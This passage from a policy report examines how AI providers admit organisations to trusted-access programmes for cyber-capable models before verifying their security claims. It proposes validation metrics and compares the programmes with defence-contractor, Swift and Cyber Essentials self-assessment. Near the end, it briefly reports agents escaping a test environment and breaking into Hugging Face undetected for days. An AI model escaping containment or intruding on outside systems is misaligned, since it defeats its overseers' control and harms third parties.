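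De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had access and that nobody had published how they qualified. Fortune's figure was about twice as high, perhaps because it covers a different group. De Mooy calls the list industrial policy without accountability, and argues that researchers and smaller firms have no standing to negotiate a place on it. Doc McConnell, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told Federal News Network (*AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*) that classified tests and nondisclosure requirements would delay getting the models to defenders who could use them now.

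Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, makes a longer case for public criteria by comparing access to frontier models with the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. In the early years of disclosure, some researchers published flaws immediately and some software makers denied them, which harmed users. Shared rules later gave software makers time to repair flaws and protected researchers from being treated as criminals.

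The paper predicts that private selection will go wrong in similar ways. No AI company knows all the technology that power, telecoms and finance depend on, so its choices could leave whole sectors uncovered. Rejected companies cannot tell whether they were rejected for risk, relevance or a lack of connections, while their admitted competitors gain an advantage with customers. Without coordination, a developer could also release capabilities faster than defenders can deal with the flaws those capabilities expose. The paper calls for published rules on who is eligible, what participants must do, who gets access first, who coordinates, and who defines and enforces the terms.

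The paper would base eligibility on risk, favouring organisations whose disruption would harm national security, the economy or public safety. All four authors work at Comcast, a telecoms company that would probably qualify, though their argument has force whoever makes it. A larger difficulty is that an essential organisation, such as a regional power company, can be badly protected. The paper includes secure handling among participants' duties but does not explain how anyone would check it.

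Anthropic has not published a full defence of its discretion over who gets access, but in October it listed reasons why an organisation might not get it. Some of these would be hard to turn into fixed rules. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the capabilities to other uses, and whether the laws where an organisation operates could force it to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An honest firm with excellent security could be refused on any of these grounds. A public rule would have to name countries or customers, and a dishonest applicant could arrange its paperwork to fit.

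This is a reasonable argument for keeping some judgements private, but not security requirements. An attacker gains very little from learning that members must use passkeys, and Anthropic already publishes its list of controls for all three tiers. The government could do the same for trusted partners without revealing how it tests models. De Mooy notes that export-control rules have worked this way for decades, with public thresholds and classified methods of assessment.

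### A legitimate applicant can still have weak security

Even if Anthropic confirms everything in Larkfield's application about itself and its work, the identity check covers only the administrator who applied. Anthropic's instructions mention no such check for the twelve testers who will use the model. For them, Anthropic relies on Larkfield's statement that it carries out background checks.

Larkfield qualified because of its CREST accreditation. Unless CREST asked about devices, nothing in Larkfield's file would alert a reviewer that three of its testers work on their own laptops.

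## Where access runs ahead of checking, and how to measure it

Larkfield got its access before anyone had checked its testers' laptops. Access can also run ahead of checking later, when a provider changes its rules or a member adds people, cloud accounts or clients. A provider can measure the gap if it records when it approved each member and when it checked each control.

### Quick decisions

In October 2026 Anthropic aimed to answer applications within seven business days, and it later set a target of two days for Defense Access. The answer may be a request for more information, but a straightforward applicant can presumably get approval within two days. On an individual or Team plan, access then turns on without any further step.

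In two days, a reviewer can match a company to a public register but can't inspect its laptops or test how its staff log in. This leaves few claims unchecked for Defense Access, because Anthropic asks for only two controls and the Console enforces the one on API keys. On day 2, the main claim still unvalidated is the one about MFA. The claim about API keys is also unvalidated if the customer reaches Claude by a route other than the Console.

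Red Team reviews take two weeks or more, which gives Anthropic time to test some of the claimed controls. But the documents it asks for at this stage are mostly about the team's work.

Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider get Mythos about five business days after approval. Anthropic describes contract and set-up steps during this wait, but no security checks. A provider could use a wait like this to validate one or two security controls without delaying access further.

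### Members admitted under earlier rules

Anthropic did not ask existing members to apply again when it merged its two schemes. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic would evaluate members of the older verification programme automatically for the new models. An automatic evaluation has to rely on information Anthropic already holds, and the public instructions for the older programme included no questions about devices or networks. Anthropic may have collected device and network information in other ways, such as through contracts. If it did not, some members may hold a tier without having attested to its controls. A reviewer would first have to get a statement from those members, then test it.

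Organisations joining Glasswing had to meet security requirements before they gained access, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. They may therefore have been checked before they moved into the Specialized tier without reapproval, but any check was against the requirements of the time, which may differ from today's Specialized list. Anthropic could still require a new approval for later models.

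OpenAI has required some existing members to verify again, but only because a technical problem had ended their access to Daybreak Blue. In a thread on its community forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, OpenAI said the error was its own, but that it would judge the new applications by its current requirements and might not restore access. Applying current requirements to existing members can catch those who no longer qualify, but it can also shut out legitimate users. One person in the thread failed the new identity check and then could not start another.

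### Grace periods for new controls

An organisation that got Defense Access on 6 October 2026 could use it for 70 days before Anthropic's phishing-resistant MFA rule took effect on 15 December. During that time, a reviewer could confirm that the organisation met every requirement in force and still find that attackers could get into its accounts using a fake login page. A validation record should therefore state which version of the requirements the reviewer used.

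OpenAI tightened its login rule in two steps. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces Advanced Account Security, a new opt-in setting for ChatGPT accounts* reports that the first step required individual members using the most permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security, a set of protections against account takeover, from 1 June 2026. At that stage, the setting apparently accepted passkeys stored in software. Organisations could instead attest that they had phishing-resistant login, so OpenAI could enforce the rule for individual members but relied on organisations' word.

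The second step, the hardware passkey, had a deadline of 1 September. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, reported in July that existing members who missed it would go back to default model access. New individual applicants have no grace period, because OpenAI includes account security in the checklist they complete to get access.

On 15 December, Anthropic's Console can cut off a Defense workspace that still uses API keys. Anthropic has not described a similar consequence for a member that misses the MFA deadline, or said whether members that attested to ordinary MFA must attest again.

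### People added after approval

Larkfield can add a thirteenth tester without reapplying, and the person who adds them may not be thinking about security. This could happen in Cursor, a coding tool that offers Claude models. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* tells an administrator to create or choose a group of users, such as "Security", and apply to Anthropic's programme for that group. The group's settings page also controls its spending limits. If access follows group membership, a manager who adds a colleague to the group to raise their spending limit also gives them access to the programme.

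In Claude Enterprise, an administrator similarly attaches the programme to a role and chooses which groups have that role. A reviewer can look for users added since the attestation by comparing today's user list with the list from that date. Each added user needs a separate check of their login, device and, in the upper tiers, background screening.

### Clients and customers

Larkfield must join the programme before it can apply for separate approval to do client work. Anthropic aims to decide in about one week for each service. Larkfield must accept the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum and cannot edit or withdraw the application after submitting it.

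Anthropic can remove an organisation from the programme for unapproved client work, but it does not describe any technical barrier to such work. Its systems probably can't distinguish Larkfield's own portal from a client's, so if Larkfield started work for a client on day 21, the model would respond in the same way. Console customers can keep client work in a separate workspace without programme access. Team customers can't, so they have to keep all client work off the account until they have approval.

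The application for a managed service must also name a company officer who signs off. This makes it harder for the company to blame a junior employee if a statement turns out to be false, and gives Anthropic a senior person to hold responsible. The sign-off is weak evidence that the statement is true. Larkfield's officer, for example, would probably ask the administrator, who doesn't know about the three laptops.

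In October, Anthropic had applicants confirm six security commitments. The later version of the help page omits these and tells applicants only to confirm the terms. The commitments may now be part of the addendum, or Anthropic may have changed or dropped them. A reviewer has to get the current wording from the member or Anthropic before testing whether the member keeps the commitments.

OpenAI also lets partners serve customers through managed services or products built on its models. Some of these partners are very large suppliers. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare will use the models to protect their customers. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Anthropic also offers Mythos 5's capabilities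 through partners' products.

These customers don't need to enrol, so enrolment figures leave them out. They depend on the partner to be secure and to keep the raw model out of their reach. One careless partner could expose many customers' code, so a single check of that partner protects all of them.

### How many organisations are involved

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published on 3 September 2026, announced $1 billion for subsidised access, training, support and partnerships. By then, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. The number of organisations may be below 2,000, since one company can have several workspaces. The same article reports more than 35 partner products and services.

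Glasswing was much smaller, at roughly 200 partners after its June expansion, by CyberScoop's figures.

The kinds of organisation joining are also changing. OpenAI's new funding is for water utilities, community banks, nonprofits and others without the budgets or expertise of large companies, and OpenAI wants them to use it within six months. Anthropic's Defense tier is open to infrastructure operators of any size, and NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of the October announcement, mentions regional hospitals and municipal utilities. These organisations need help with their defences, so some will probably struggle to meet the programmes' security requirements. The share of inaccurate attestations could therefore rise as the programmes grow.

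Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it has rejected, or how many members it has audited, moved to a lower tier or removed. They may well do all of these things. Both reserve the right to refuse applicants, and Anthropic also says it may narrow or withdraw access. Without these counts, outsiders can't tell how often either company uses these powers.

If a provider publishes such counts, readers will need to know what they include. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days, so one organisation could account for several rejections. OpenAI's technical fault ended some members' access without any finding against them, and a count of removals should leave those members out.

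### Three measures of the gap

The simplest measure is the share of enrolled organisations that the provider or an independent assessor has validated:

share validated = organisations with every required control validated ÷ organisations enrolled

By this definition, Larkfield is unvalidated. Anthropic has confirmed Larkfield's API key setting through the Console and can see the firm's email domain, but that covers only two of the six controls for Red Team Access. A provider should also keep a count for each control, because otherwise it can't distinguish a firm that lacks one document from a firm that nobody has checked.

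The second measure gives more weight to organisations in higher tiers, because a false claim does more harm there. The weights could come from the CyScenarioBench success counts, 4 for Defense Access and 34 for Red Team Access. Suppose a programme has 800 Defense members and 200 Red Team members, and the provider has validated 500 of the 1,000. If those 500 include every Red Team member, the weighted share is (200 × 34 + 300 × 4) ÷ (200 × 34 + 800 × 4), or 80 per cent. If they are all Defense members, it is 20 per cent. The unweighted share is 50 per cent in both cases.

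The exact percentages mean little, but even rough weights would show whether a provider was checking mainly its low-risk members.

A provider can also weight members by their number of users, since each extra user brings another login and usually another computer. This works best within a single tier. Across tiers, a Defense member with 5,000 users would count 200 times as much as a Specialized member with that tier's maximum of 25, even though the Specialized member can do more dangerous work.

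The third measure is the time from enrolment to validation, counted separately for each tier an organisation receives. For Larkfield, the count would start on day 2 for Defense Access and on day 20 for Red Team Access.

Suppose 1,000 organisations enrol on the same day and a provider follows them for 180 days. It validates 200 on day 30, 300 on day 90 and the other 500 not at all.

| Organisations | Days unvalidated, each | Organisation-days unvalidated |
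|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 6,000 |
| 300 | 90 | 27,000 |
| 500 | 180 | 90,000 |
| **1,000** | **123 on average** | **123,000** |

The 1,000 organisations have 180,000 organisation-days of access between them. They are unvalidated for 123,000 of those days, or 68 per cent.

The provider could describe the same record more favourably by saying that it had validated half its members by day 180, after an average wait of 66 days. Both figures are correct, but the average leaves out the 500 organisations still waiting. A provider reporting waiting times should include these as "more than 180 days". The 68 per cent figure already includes them, so it is the best single measure of how far access ran ahead of checking.

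The example is simpler than a real programme because everyone joins on the same day. If a provider has validated all 500 of its members and another 500 join overnight, the validated share drops to 50 per cent even though the provider has neglected nobody. Tracking each month's new members separately avoids this problem.

The example also assumes that a validated organisation stays validated. When Larkfield adds a tester, its device claim should count as unvalidated again until someone checks the new laptop. Results that the new tester doesn't affect can stand. If a provider never reopens a result and its membership stays the same, the validated share it reports can never fall.

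Outsiders can't calculate any of these measures for either company. OpenAI has enrolled roughly 2,000, but there is no public figure for how many it has validated. To calculate all three measures, a provider would need each member's tier, seats and enrolment date, plus the date and method of every check. It could publish the totals without naming any members.

### The case for admitting first

The main argument for giving access before finishing the checks is that attackers will soon have similar tools, and defenders waiting for a reviewer lose time they could spend finding their own flaws. When Anthropic launched Glasswing in April, it expected such capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. It also warned that securing the world's software might take years, while AI could advance substantially within months.

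Checking thousands of organisations also takes a lot of staff time. If a proper check took a reviewer two working days, checking OpenAI's 2,000 organisations and workspaces would take 4,000 working days, or a year's work for about 18 people.

Glasswing offers the best evidence of what early access can achieve. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from April to July 2026, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October, CNA reports. More than 33,000 of the combined total have been rated critical or high severity so far.

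The partners' total comes from a survey with only 33 reports, according to ETV Bharat. It averages about 3,900 vulnerabilities per report, or nearly 1,000 a month, though a few very large software companies could account for most of the total. At that rate, a 30-day security check would have delayed around 1,000 findings per partner. A small company with Defense Access would presumably find far fewer.

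Partners also classified their findings differently, so the total may combine unlike findings. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times greater. With 33 reports from roughly 200 partners, assuming that the other partners did nearly as well as those that reported gives a figure close to that. But partners with impressive results had more reason to report them.

A flaw remains exploitable until someone fixes it. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 9,300 patches released so far, about 7 per cent of the combined total. The true share is probably higher, since fewer than half the reports gave patch numbers and many repairs were still under way. In the meantime, each partner has a long list of unrepaired weaknesses in its own software that would help an intruder, so its own security matters more as the model finds more flaws.

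The Glasswing results support giving defenders early access but are weaker evidence for skipping security checks. Anthropic chose the partners itself and required them to meet security conditions before they got the model, so the partners found these vulnerabilities under a system closer to one that checks security before granting access.

Quick decisions also matter more in some tiers than in others. They are easy to defend for Defense Access, which covers most of the urgent work of confirming vulnerabilities and responding to attacks, and where the filters still block most multi-stage attacks. A Red Team applicant that qualifies for Defense Access can use it while waiting, so spending a few more days checking its laptops would do it relatively little harm.

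### Admission is not a security control

In a TechRadar opinion piece, an engineer who works on AI security standards argues that restricted access is only "the vendor's admission process" and that being admitted doesn't make an organisation ready to use the model safely. The engineer wants each organisation to run its own test before connecting a cyber model to real systems, with a yes-or-no decision on five matters: who can reach the model, what data leaves the organisation, what the model may do, how to shut it off, and who is in charge.

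The piece is mainly about protecting the customer from the model and its vendor, whereas a provider also needs to protect everyone else from misuse of the customer's access. Much of the test is useful for both purposes. The piece recommends that the organisation trace every route to the model, including those used by contractors and integration partners. A member that can't do this can't truthfully attest that everyone with access uses phishing-resistant login. The piece also recommends rehearsing how to cut off access and storing logs where the model can't alter them. Both measures would also help after a login is stolen.

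Some members already present admission as evidence of good practice. Mondoo, which sells vulnerability management, told potential customers that its acceptance into Anthropic's programme was "an independent read on how a company actually operates". By Mondoo's account, Anthropic looked at who was applying, what they build and how they would use the access. Passing that review is a reasonable signal of legitimacy, but the review as Mondoo describes it did not cover how the company protects its accounts and devices. If a firm's admission rests partly on its own attestation, a client that treats admission as proof of security is partly relying on the firm's word without realising it.

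In August 2026 CNN reported on incidents apparently caused by a testing partner's misconfigured environment. These involved evaluation partners, which test models for AI developers, rather than members of trusted-access programmes, so they shouldn't be counted as members' failures. They are still relevant because evaluation partners are also outside organisations with direct access to a model, and developers depend on them to set up their own systems correctly.

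A provider that admits organisations before checking their security claims has to rely more on detecting misuse afterwards. Detection can be slow even inside the provider's own systems. Engadget reports that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An intruder using a penetration tester's account could take even longer to find.

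## What happened when other sectors relied on self-assessment

Larkfield's administrator unknowingly made a false statement about the firm's devices. Defence contractors, banks and British companies have also vouched for their own security for years, and all three sectors have added some form of outside check. We can learn a fair amount from their experience about how self-assessment goes wrong, but much less about how often it does.

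### How US defence contractors score themselves

The US Department of Defense buys from about 200,000 companies. Many of them hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not secret. Since 2016 the department has required these companies to meet 110 security requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US government's audit office. The requirements come from NIST SP 800-171, a standard written by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

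A company that meets all 110 requirements scores 110. For each requirement missed, a company subtracts one, three or five points, depending on how much harm the gap could do. The lowest possible score is −203. DIBCAC (2020), the department's centre for assessing contractors, said the score was not designed to credit partial implementation, "with minor exceptions". One exception is that a company with multi-factor login only for administrators and remote users loses three points instead of five.

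The department also records how much it trusts each score. Under the scoring rules in DoD (2020), a self-assessment gets a "Low" confidence level because the contractor generated the score. For medium confidence, government staff review the contractor's documents and discuss them with the contractor. For high confidence, they also watch the contractor's staff at work. An AI provider could copy these labels with almost no effort. If it marked the device claim in Larkfield's file "low confidence", anyone reading the file later would know that nobody had checked the claim.

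Under the reporting clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), contractors can admit to shortfalls. A company can report a score of 70, and must give the date by which it expects to reach the full 110. Applicants to Anthropic's programme instead attest that they have the controls for a tier, so an applicant two months from finishing them has to wait, accept a lower tier or overstate its position.

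For years, the department did little to check the claims. According to GAO, a 2019 inspector-general audit found that companies did not consistently implement the requirements. Inside Defense reports that the audit also found that the department often failed to verify compliance (*Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*).

### Two settlements

Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover money from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. Private individuals can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers.

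MORSECORP, a Massachusetts software company with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million and admitted these facts, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The law firm Alston & Bird adds that the company had implemented only 22 per cent of the controls, about 24 of the 110.

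The consultant's review came 18 months after the self-assessment, so it does not prove what the score should have been in January 2021. But MORSECORP admitted that it had not fully implemented the controls at any time between January 2018 and February 2023, and neglect over 18 months is unlikely to explain the whole 246-point difference between the two scores. It also admitted that until January 2021 it had no consolidated written plan describing where its systems began and ended, and a company without such a plan can hardly know what it is scoring.

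The company left the 104 in the government's database until June 2023, 11 months after the consultant's finding and three months after it received a subpoena. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls this the first False Claims Act settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its own score promptly after an outside assessment produced a lower one. Trusted-access programmes need a similar duty to correct attestations. If Larkfield's administrator discovers the three personal laptops in November, the firm will then know that its October attestation is false.

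No routine government check uncovered the false score. Foley (2025) reports that Kevin Berich, MORSECORP's head of security, filed the lawsuit in January 2023. His share of the settlement was $851,000.

In a second, more recent case, the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, on 3 November 2026. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that they submitted inaccurate assessments, lacked security plans for much of the period from 2018 to 2024, and had not fully implemented the required controls. It also alleged that they stored defence information with a cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the required standard. The government did not identify a specific attack or breach. Legal 500 presents these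 claims as allegations, whereas MORSECORP admitted the facts in its case.

### How often the scores are wrong

Settlements are not enough to answer this question, because they cover only companies that somebody reported or investigated. The government's own assessments cover a broader group. *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* (Henderson and Spence, 2022) lists the ten requirements that contractors most often failed to meet. Encryption validated to a federal standard came first and multi-factor authentication came second. Companies therefore often get multi-factor authentication wrong, and every tier of Anthropic's programme relies on it. The ranking does not show how many of these contractors had claimed to meet the requirements.

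Contractors have doubts about their own scores. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) reports on a survey commissioned by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors. The average self-reported score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports that confidence in the scores' accuracy fell by 24 percentage points over the same period. Some companies may have inflated their scores as outside assessments approached, or they may have studied the requirements more closely and realised how easy they are to misjudge. An average of 51 also means that many contractors honestly report large shortfalls.

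The closest available figure to a failure rate comes from contractors that have had an outside assessment. In a study reported by MeriTalk, 63 per cent of these contractors said they had passed on the first attempt, and 97 per cent had paid for outside help to prepare. A company that books an assessment presumably expects to pass, so up to 37 per cent may have misjudged their own readiness. Contractors that have not been assessed are probably less ready. The pass rate is self-reported.

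None of these figures comes from comparing self-scores with assessed scores across a representative group of companies. They are enough to reject the assumption that self-assessments are nearly always right, but not to estimate an error rate for members of Anthropic's or OpenAI's programmes.

### Adding outside assessment, then suspending it

The US Department of Defense established the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to confirm that contractors met existing cybersecurity requirements, and simplified it in 2024. GAO describes three levels, which depend on how sensitive the information contractors handle is.

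| Level | Information held | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Ordinary contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| **2** | CUI | 110 | The company, or an accredited outside organisation if the information is defence-related, every three years |
| **3** | Critical CUI | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

At Levels 2 and 3, the company must also affirm every year that it still meets the requirements.

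Self-assessments for the first two levels took effect on 10 November 2025. Outside assessments for Level 2 were due a year later, and government assessments for Level 3 a year after that (McGuireWoods, 2026). On 13 July 2026 the War Department suspended the second phase. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed compliance costs, especially for small businesses, and said there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline (War Department, 2026).

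GAO had warned about the shortage of assessors in March. The department had authorised private organisations to do the assessments without planning for what would happen if they could not do enough. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised organisations and 633 certified assessors. If just one contractor in ten needed an outside assessment every three years, each organisation would have to complete about 72 a year. AI providers have far fewer members to check, but they could face the same shortage if they announce a deadline before they have anyone to do the assessments.

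The cost argument against outside assessment is fairly weak. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* cites Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two groups are otherwise similar, removing the outside assessor saves only about a third of the cost. Most of the rest presumably goes on putting the controls in place and documenting them, and companies have had to meet the 110 requirements since 2016 anyway. A third is still a lot for a small firm. The head of one five-person company told Congress that it had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare, pay an assessor and fix any faults.

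Davies also argued that "compliance doesn't equal security", since an assessment is a check at one point in time. That is true, and a company can become careless a month after passing. But self-assessment has the same limitation and is less reliable, so this is a reason to check more often rather than to go back to self-assessment alone.

On 3 September a memo required contracting officers to remove outside assessments from contracts. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the department's review task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems. The pause was still in place on 18 November, eight days after the second phase was due to begin, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Going into December 2026, contractors therefore still have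 to assess themselves, and the Justice Department can still pursue those that submit false scores.

### Swift and its member banks

Swift runs the messaging network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. In 2016, according to the consultancy Elevate Consult, attackers used a Bangladeshi bank's compromised Swift credentials to send fraudulent instructions and stole about $81 million. Swift's network could deliver these instructions while working exactly as designed, because the attackers were using a legitimate member's access. Abuse of such access is also the main danger in a trusted-access programme.

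Swift responded with a set of mandatory security controls. From 2017, each member had to attest to its own compliance and could let other members see the attestation. Other banks could then consider a member's security when deciding how to do business with it. Swift's head of customer security said at the time that self-attestation was meant to "create momentum" for improvements, according to Finextra's *Swift publishes policy guidance for self-administered customer security controls*.

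From July 2021, Swift required members to support their self-attestations with an independent assessment. Bottomline's *SWIFT Customer Security Programme* says the members themselves had asked for this. They had good reason to, because a bank that relies on another bank's attestation is exposed if that attestation is wrong. Swift reported that more than 94 per cent of the customers that attested in the first year also submitted an independent assessment. About 90 per cent of customers attested, so roughly 85 per cent of all customers had their claims independently assessed.

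This is fast for thousands of banks in over 200 countries, especially compared with CMMC, which has spent six years trying to introduce outside assessments. But Swift made the change easier by allowing a bank's own staff to do the assessments. Swift's *Helping customers strengthen their cyber defences* lists the compliance office, risk office and internal audit as suitable teams. An internal auditor is more likely to find a fault than the manager who runs the system, but still works for the bank making the claim. This report uses "independent assessor" to mean a body other than the applicant and the provider, so many of Swift's independent assessments may not qualify. Similarly, if Larkfield's finance director checked the administrator's form, Anthropic would still be relying only on Larkfield's own claims.

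The 94 per cent figure counts assessments submitted but doesn't show how many claims the assessors found to be wrong, so we can't tell from it whether attestations became more accurate. An assessor could also misunderstand the rules. The Payments Association reports that security analysts have found gaps in knowledge among the Swift users who carry out the assessments and attestations.

Swift changes its controls every year, so a bank that passed last year may have new gaps even if it changed nothing. Members attest again between July and December, according to Deloitte, so they don't keep access under rules that no longer apply.

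### Cyber Essentials and Cyber Essentials Plus

Cyber Essentials is a British certification scheme backed by the government's National Cyber Security Centre. It covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control of user accounts, and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, a senior person signs a declaration that the answers are true, and an outside certification body reviews them. The reviewer can spot an answer that breaks the rules but does not see the organisation's computers directly.

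Cyber Essentials Plus has the same requirements as Cyber Essentials, in the same five areas, but an assessor also tests whether the organisation meets them. The assessor scans the organisation's systems for known weaknesses and examines a sample of devices that represents the types in use. The scheme is a good model for separating a claim from its validation, because an organisation moves up a level by having someone confirm that it meets the same requirements. In Anthropic's programme, by contrast, a higher tier mainly brings more requirements.

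Sampling keeps the cost down, but it can miss faults that affect only some devices. Suppose Larkfield's testers use nine company laptops and three personal ones, and an assessor picks three of the twelve at random. The chance of missing all the personal laptops is (9 × 8 × 7) ÷ (12 × 11 × 10), or about 38 per cent. If the assessor picks from an inventory that lists only the company laptops, the sample will miss all the personal ones, however large it is. Cyber Essentials generally counts a personal computer as within scope if staff use it to reach company data, but the rule helps only if someone tells the assessor that the computer exists.

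A scheme with two levels like these could measure how often organisations pass the questionnaire and then fail the test. That rate would probably understate how often self-assessments are wrong, because organisations choose to take the test and can prepare for it. The scheme would also have to count faults that organisations repaired during the assessment, since their original answers were wrong.

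### Dishonesty, misreading and scope

A false statement about security can come from dishonesty, from misreading the requirement, or from leaving out a person, device or supplier that the requirement covers. Each cause calls for a different remedy.

Dishonesty is the hardest to establish, because it requires showing what the company knew. It is unclear from the published facts whether the person who entered MORSECORP's score of 104 in January 2021 was lying or had little idea of the company's security. Leaving that score in place for 11 months after the consultant's warning is much harder to explain innocently. A company that makes an honest mistake can therefore become dishonest by knowingly leaving it uncorrected, so the date on which it learned of the fault is important evidence.

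Companies probably often misread requirements that contain an easily overlooked detail, such as the two at the top of Henderson and Spence's list. A company may encrypt its data with a good product that nobody has validated to the federal standard, and may require a second login factor only for administrators. Its staff could truthfully say "we use encryption" and "we have MFA", but the company would still fail both requirements. The list does not give causes, so some of the companies that failed may simply have lacked the controls. Companies could misread the phrase "organization-controlled devices" in Anthropic's rules in the same way, and a clear definition would prevent much of this before anyone ran a test.

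Errors of scope appear in both settlements. MORSECORP used an outside company to host its email without ensuring that the host met the required security standard, and the government made a similar allegation about ILC's cloud storage. A contractor that considers only its own office can easily overlook a supplier, and unclear rules make such errors more likely. At the November hearing, small contractors said that the government marked CUI inconsistently, which can lead companies to secure far more than they need to. The same confusion could presumably lead other companies to leave out something that needs protection.

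Larkfield's false device claim is an error of scope. The administrator understood the requirement and believed the firm met it, but considered only the laptops the firm had bought. A threat of punishment would not have prevented this, because the administrator didn't know the claim was false. Asking for a list of every computer each tester uses might have prevented it.

A single fault can involve more than one of these. A company may leave out its contractors because it misread "staff", then keep quiet when somebody points out the mistake. A reviewer who finds a false claim should therefore record what the company said, what it had included, and when it learned the truth. The reviewer doesn't have to decide at once whether the company lied.

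### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The Pentagon has defence contractors judge themselves against 110 requirements, whereas an AI provider asks a Red Team applicant to attest to only six controls. Suppose a company has a 95 per cent chance of judging each requirement correctly and its mistakes are independent. It would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of getting all 110 right and about a 74 per cent chance of getting all six right. These figures are only illustrative, because real mistakes tend to cluster in badly run companies. But with so few controls, completely accurate attestations are likely to be more common in AI programmes, and a provider could probably check every control instead of a selection.

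Applicants may be under more pressure than contractors to give the desired answer, though, because they can't report a shortfall along with a date for fixing it, as contractors can.

AI providers can act much faster than a government department. The Pentagon may depend on a contractor for a part that nobody else makes, and cancelling a contract can take months. Anthropic can switch off a workspace as soon as its Console detects settings that break the tier's rules. This is an advantage over all three older regimes, but only for faults the provider can see. Larkfield got its access only because the Console could not detect personal laptops.

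Providers can also see how members use the model, at least where they retain data. The Pentagon has no comparable view of a contractor's daily work. The number of accounts, the times of use and the kinds of request could reveal an error of scope, such as 20 active users at a firm that listed 12. But usage records are poor evidence of most security controls, because a request can look the same whether it comes from a well-protected laptop or a neglected one.

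However, AI providers cannot issue subpoenas, and MORSECORP corrected its score only after it received one. A provider can ask a member for evidence and remove it if it refuses. That is a strong threat to an organisation that depends on the model, but not to one that has already got what it wanted. The False Claims Act also has no obvious counterpart in these programmes, since it concerns claims for government money and here the member usually pays the provider. A provider could presumably sue for breach of contract, but it might struggle to prove a loss if nobody had misused the account.

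The Act's reward for whistleblowers may be the hardest part to replace. MORSECORP's head of security knew far more about its systems than an outside reviewer could have learned from its paperwork. He had a legal route for reporting what he knew and a financial reason to use it. A Larkfield tester who works on a personal laptop also knows something that Anthropic doesn't, but may not know that the firm has promised this doesn't happen.

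Swift is the closest parallel to an AI provider, because it is a private body without a regulator's powers and attackers target its members' logins. It partly makes up for its lack of powers by involving other members and supervisors. Bottomline says Swift can tell other members about a bank that does not comply and report it to the local authorities, and Swift's *Customer Security Programme* says that supervisors can see the attestation results. Banks already have supervisors with legal powers over them, but most penetration testing firms and independent researchers do not, so if Anthropic or OpenAI sent a similar report, there might be nobody with the authority to act on it.

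## Testing each claimed control

A provider that accepts Larkfield's attestation without testing it is relying on the odds that an applicant's claim is true. Those odds depend on how many applicants have the control and how many of those without it claim to have it.

### How much a "yes" is worth

In an example with invented numbers, 80 of 100 applicants have a particular control. Of the other 20, six admit that they don't have it and 14 claim that they do, some by honest mistake, like Larkfield. The provider therefore receives 94 claims, of which 80 are true.

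| Check | False claims that pass | Claims accepted | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 94 | 85% |
| Documents, passing 30% of false claims | 4.2 | 84.2 | 95% |
| Direct test, passing 5% of false claims | 0.7 | 80.7 | 99% |

In general:

share true = H ÷ (H + F × p)

H is the number of applicants that have the control, F is the number of false claims, and p is the share of false claims that pass the check.

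Checks add more when fewer applicants have the control. Suppose only 50 of the 100 applicants have it, and the other 50 claim it at the same rate as before, so that 35 claims are false. Without a check, 59 per cent of the claims are true. Checking documents raises this to 83 per cent, and a direct test to 97 per cent. A provider with little time should therefore test the controls that applicants most often lack.

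A Red Team applicant makes six claims. If each is 85 per cent likely to be true, and errors are independent, all six are true for 38 per cent of applicants. Testing every control directly raises this to about 95 per cent. In practice errors cluster, so the figure without testing is probably higher than 38 per cent.

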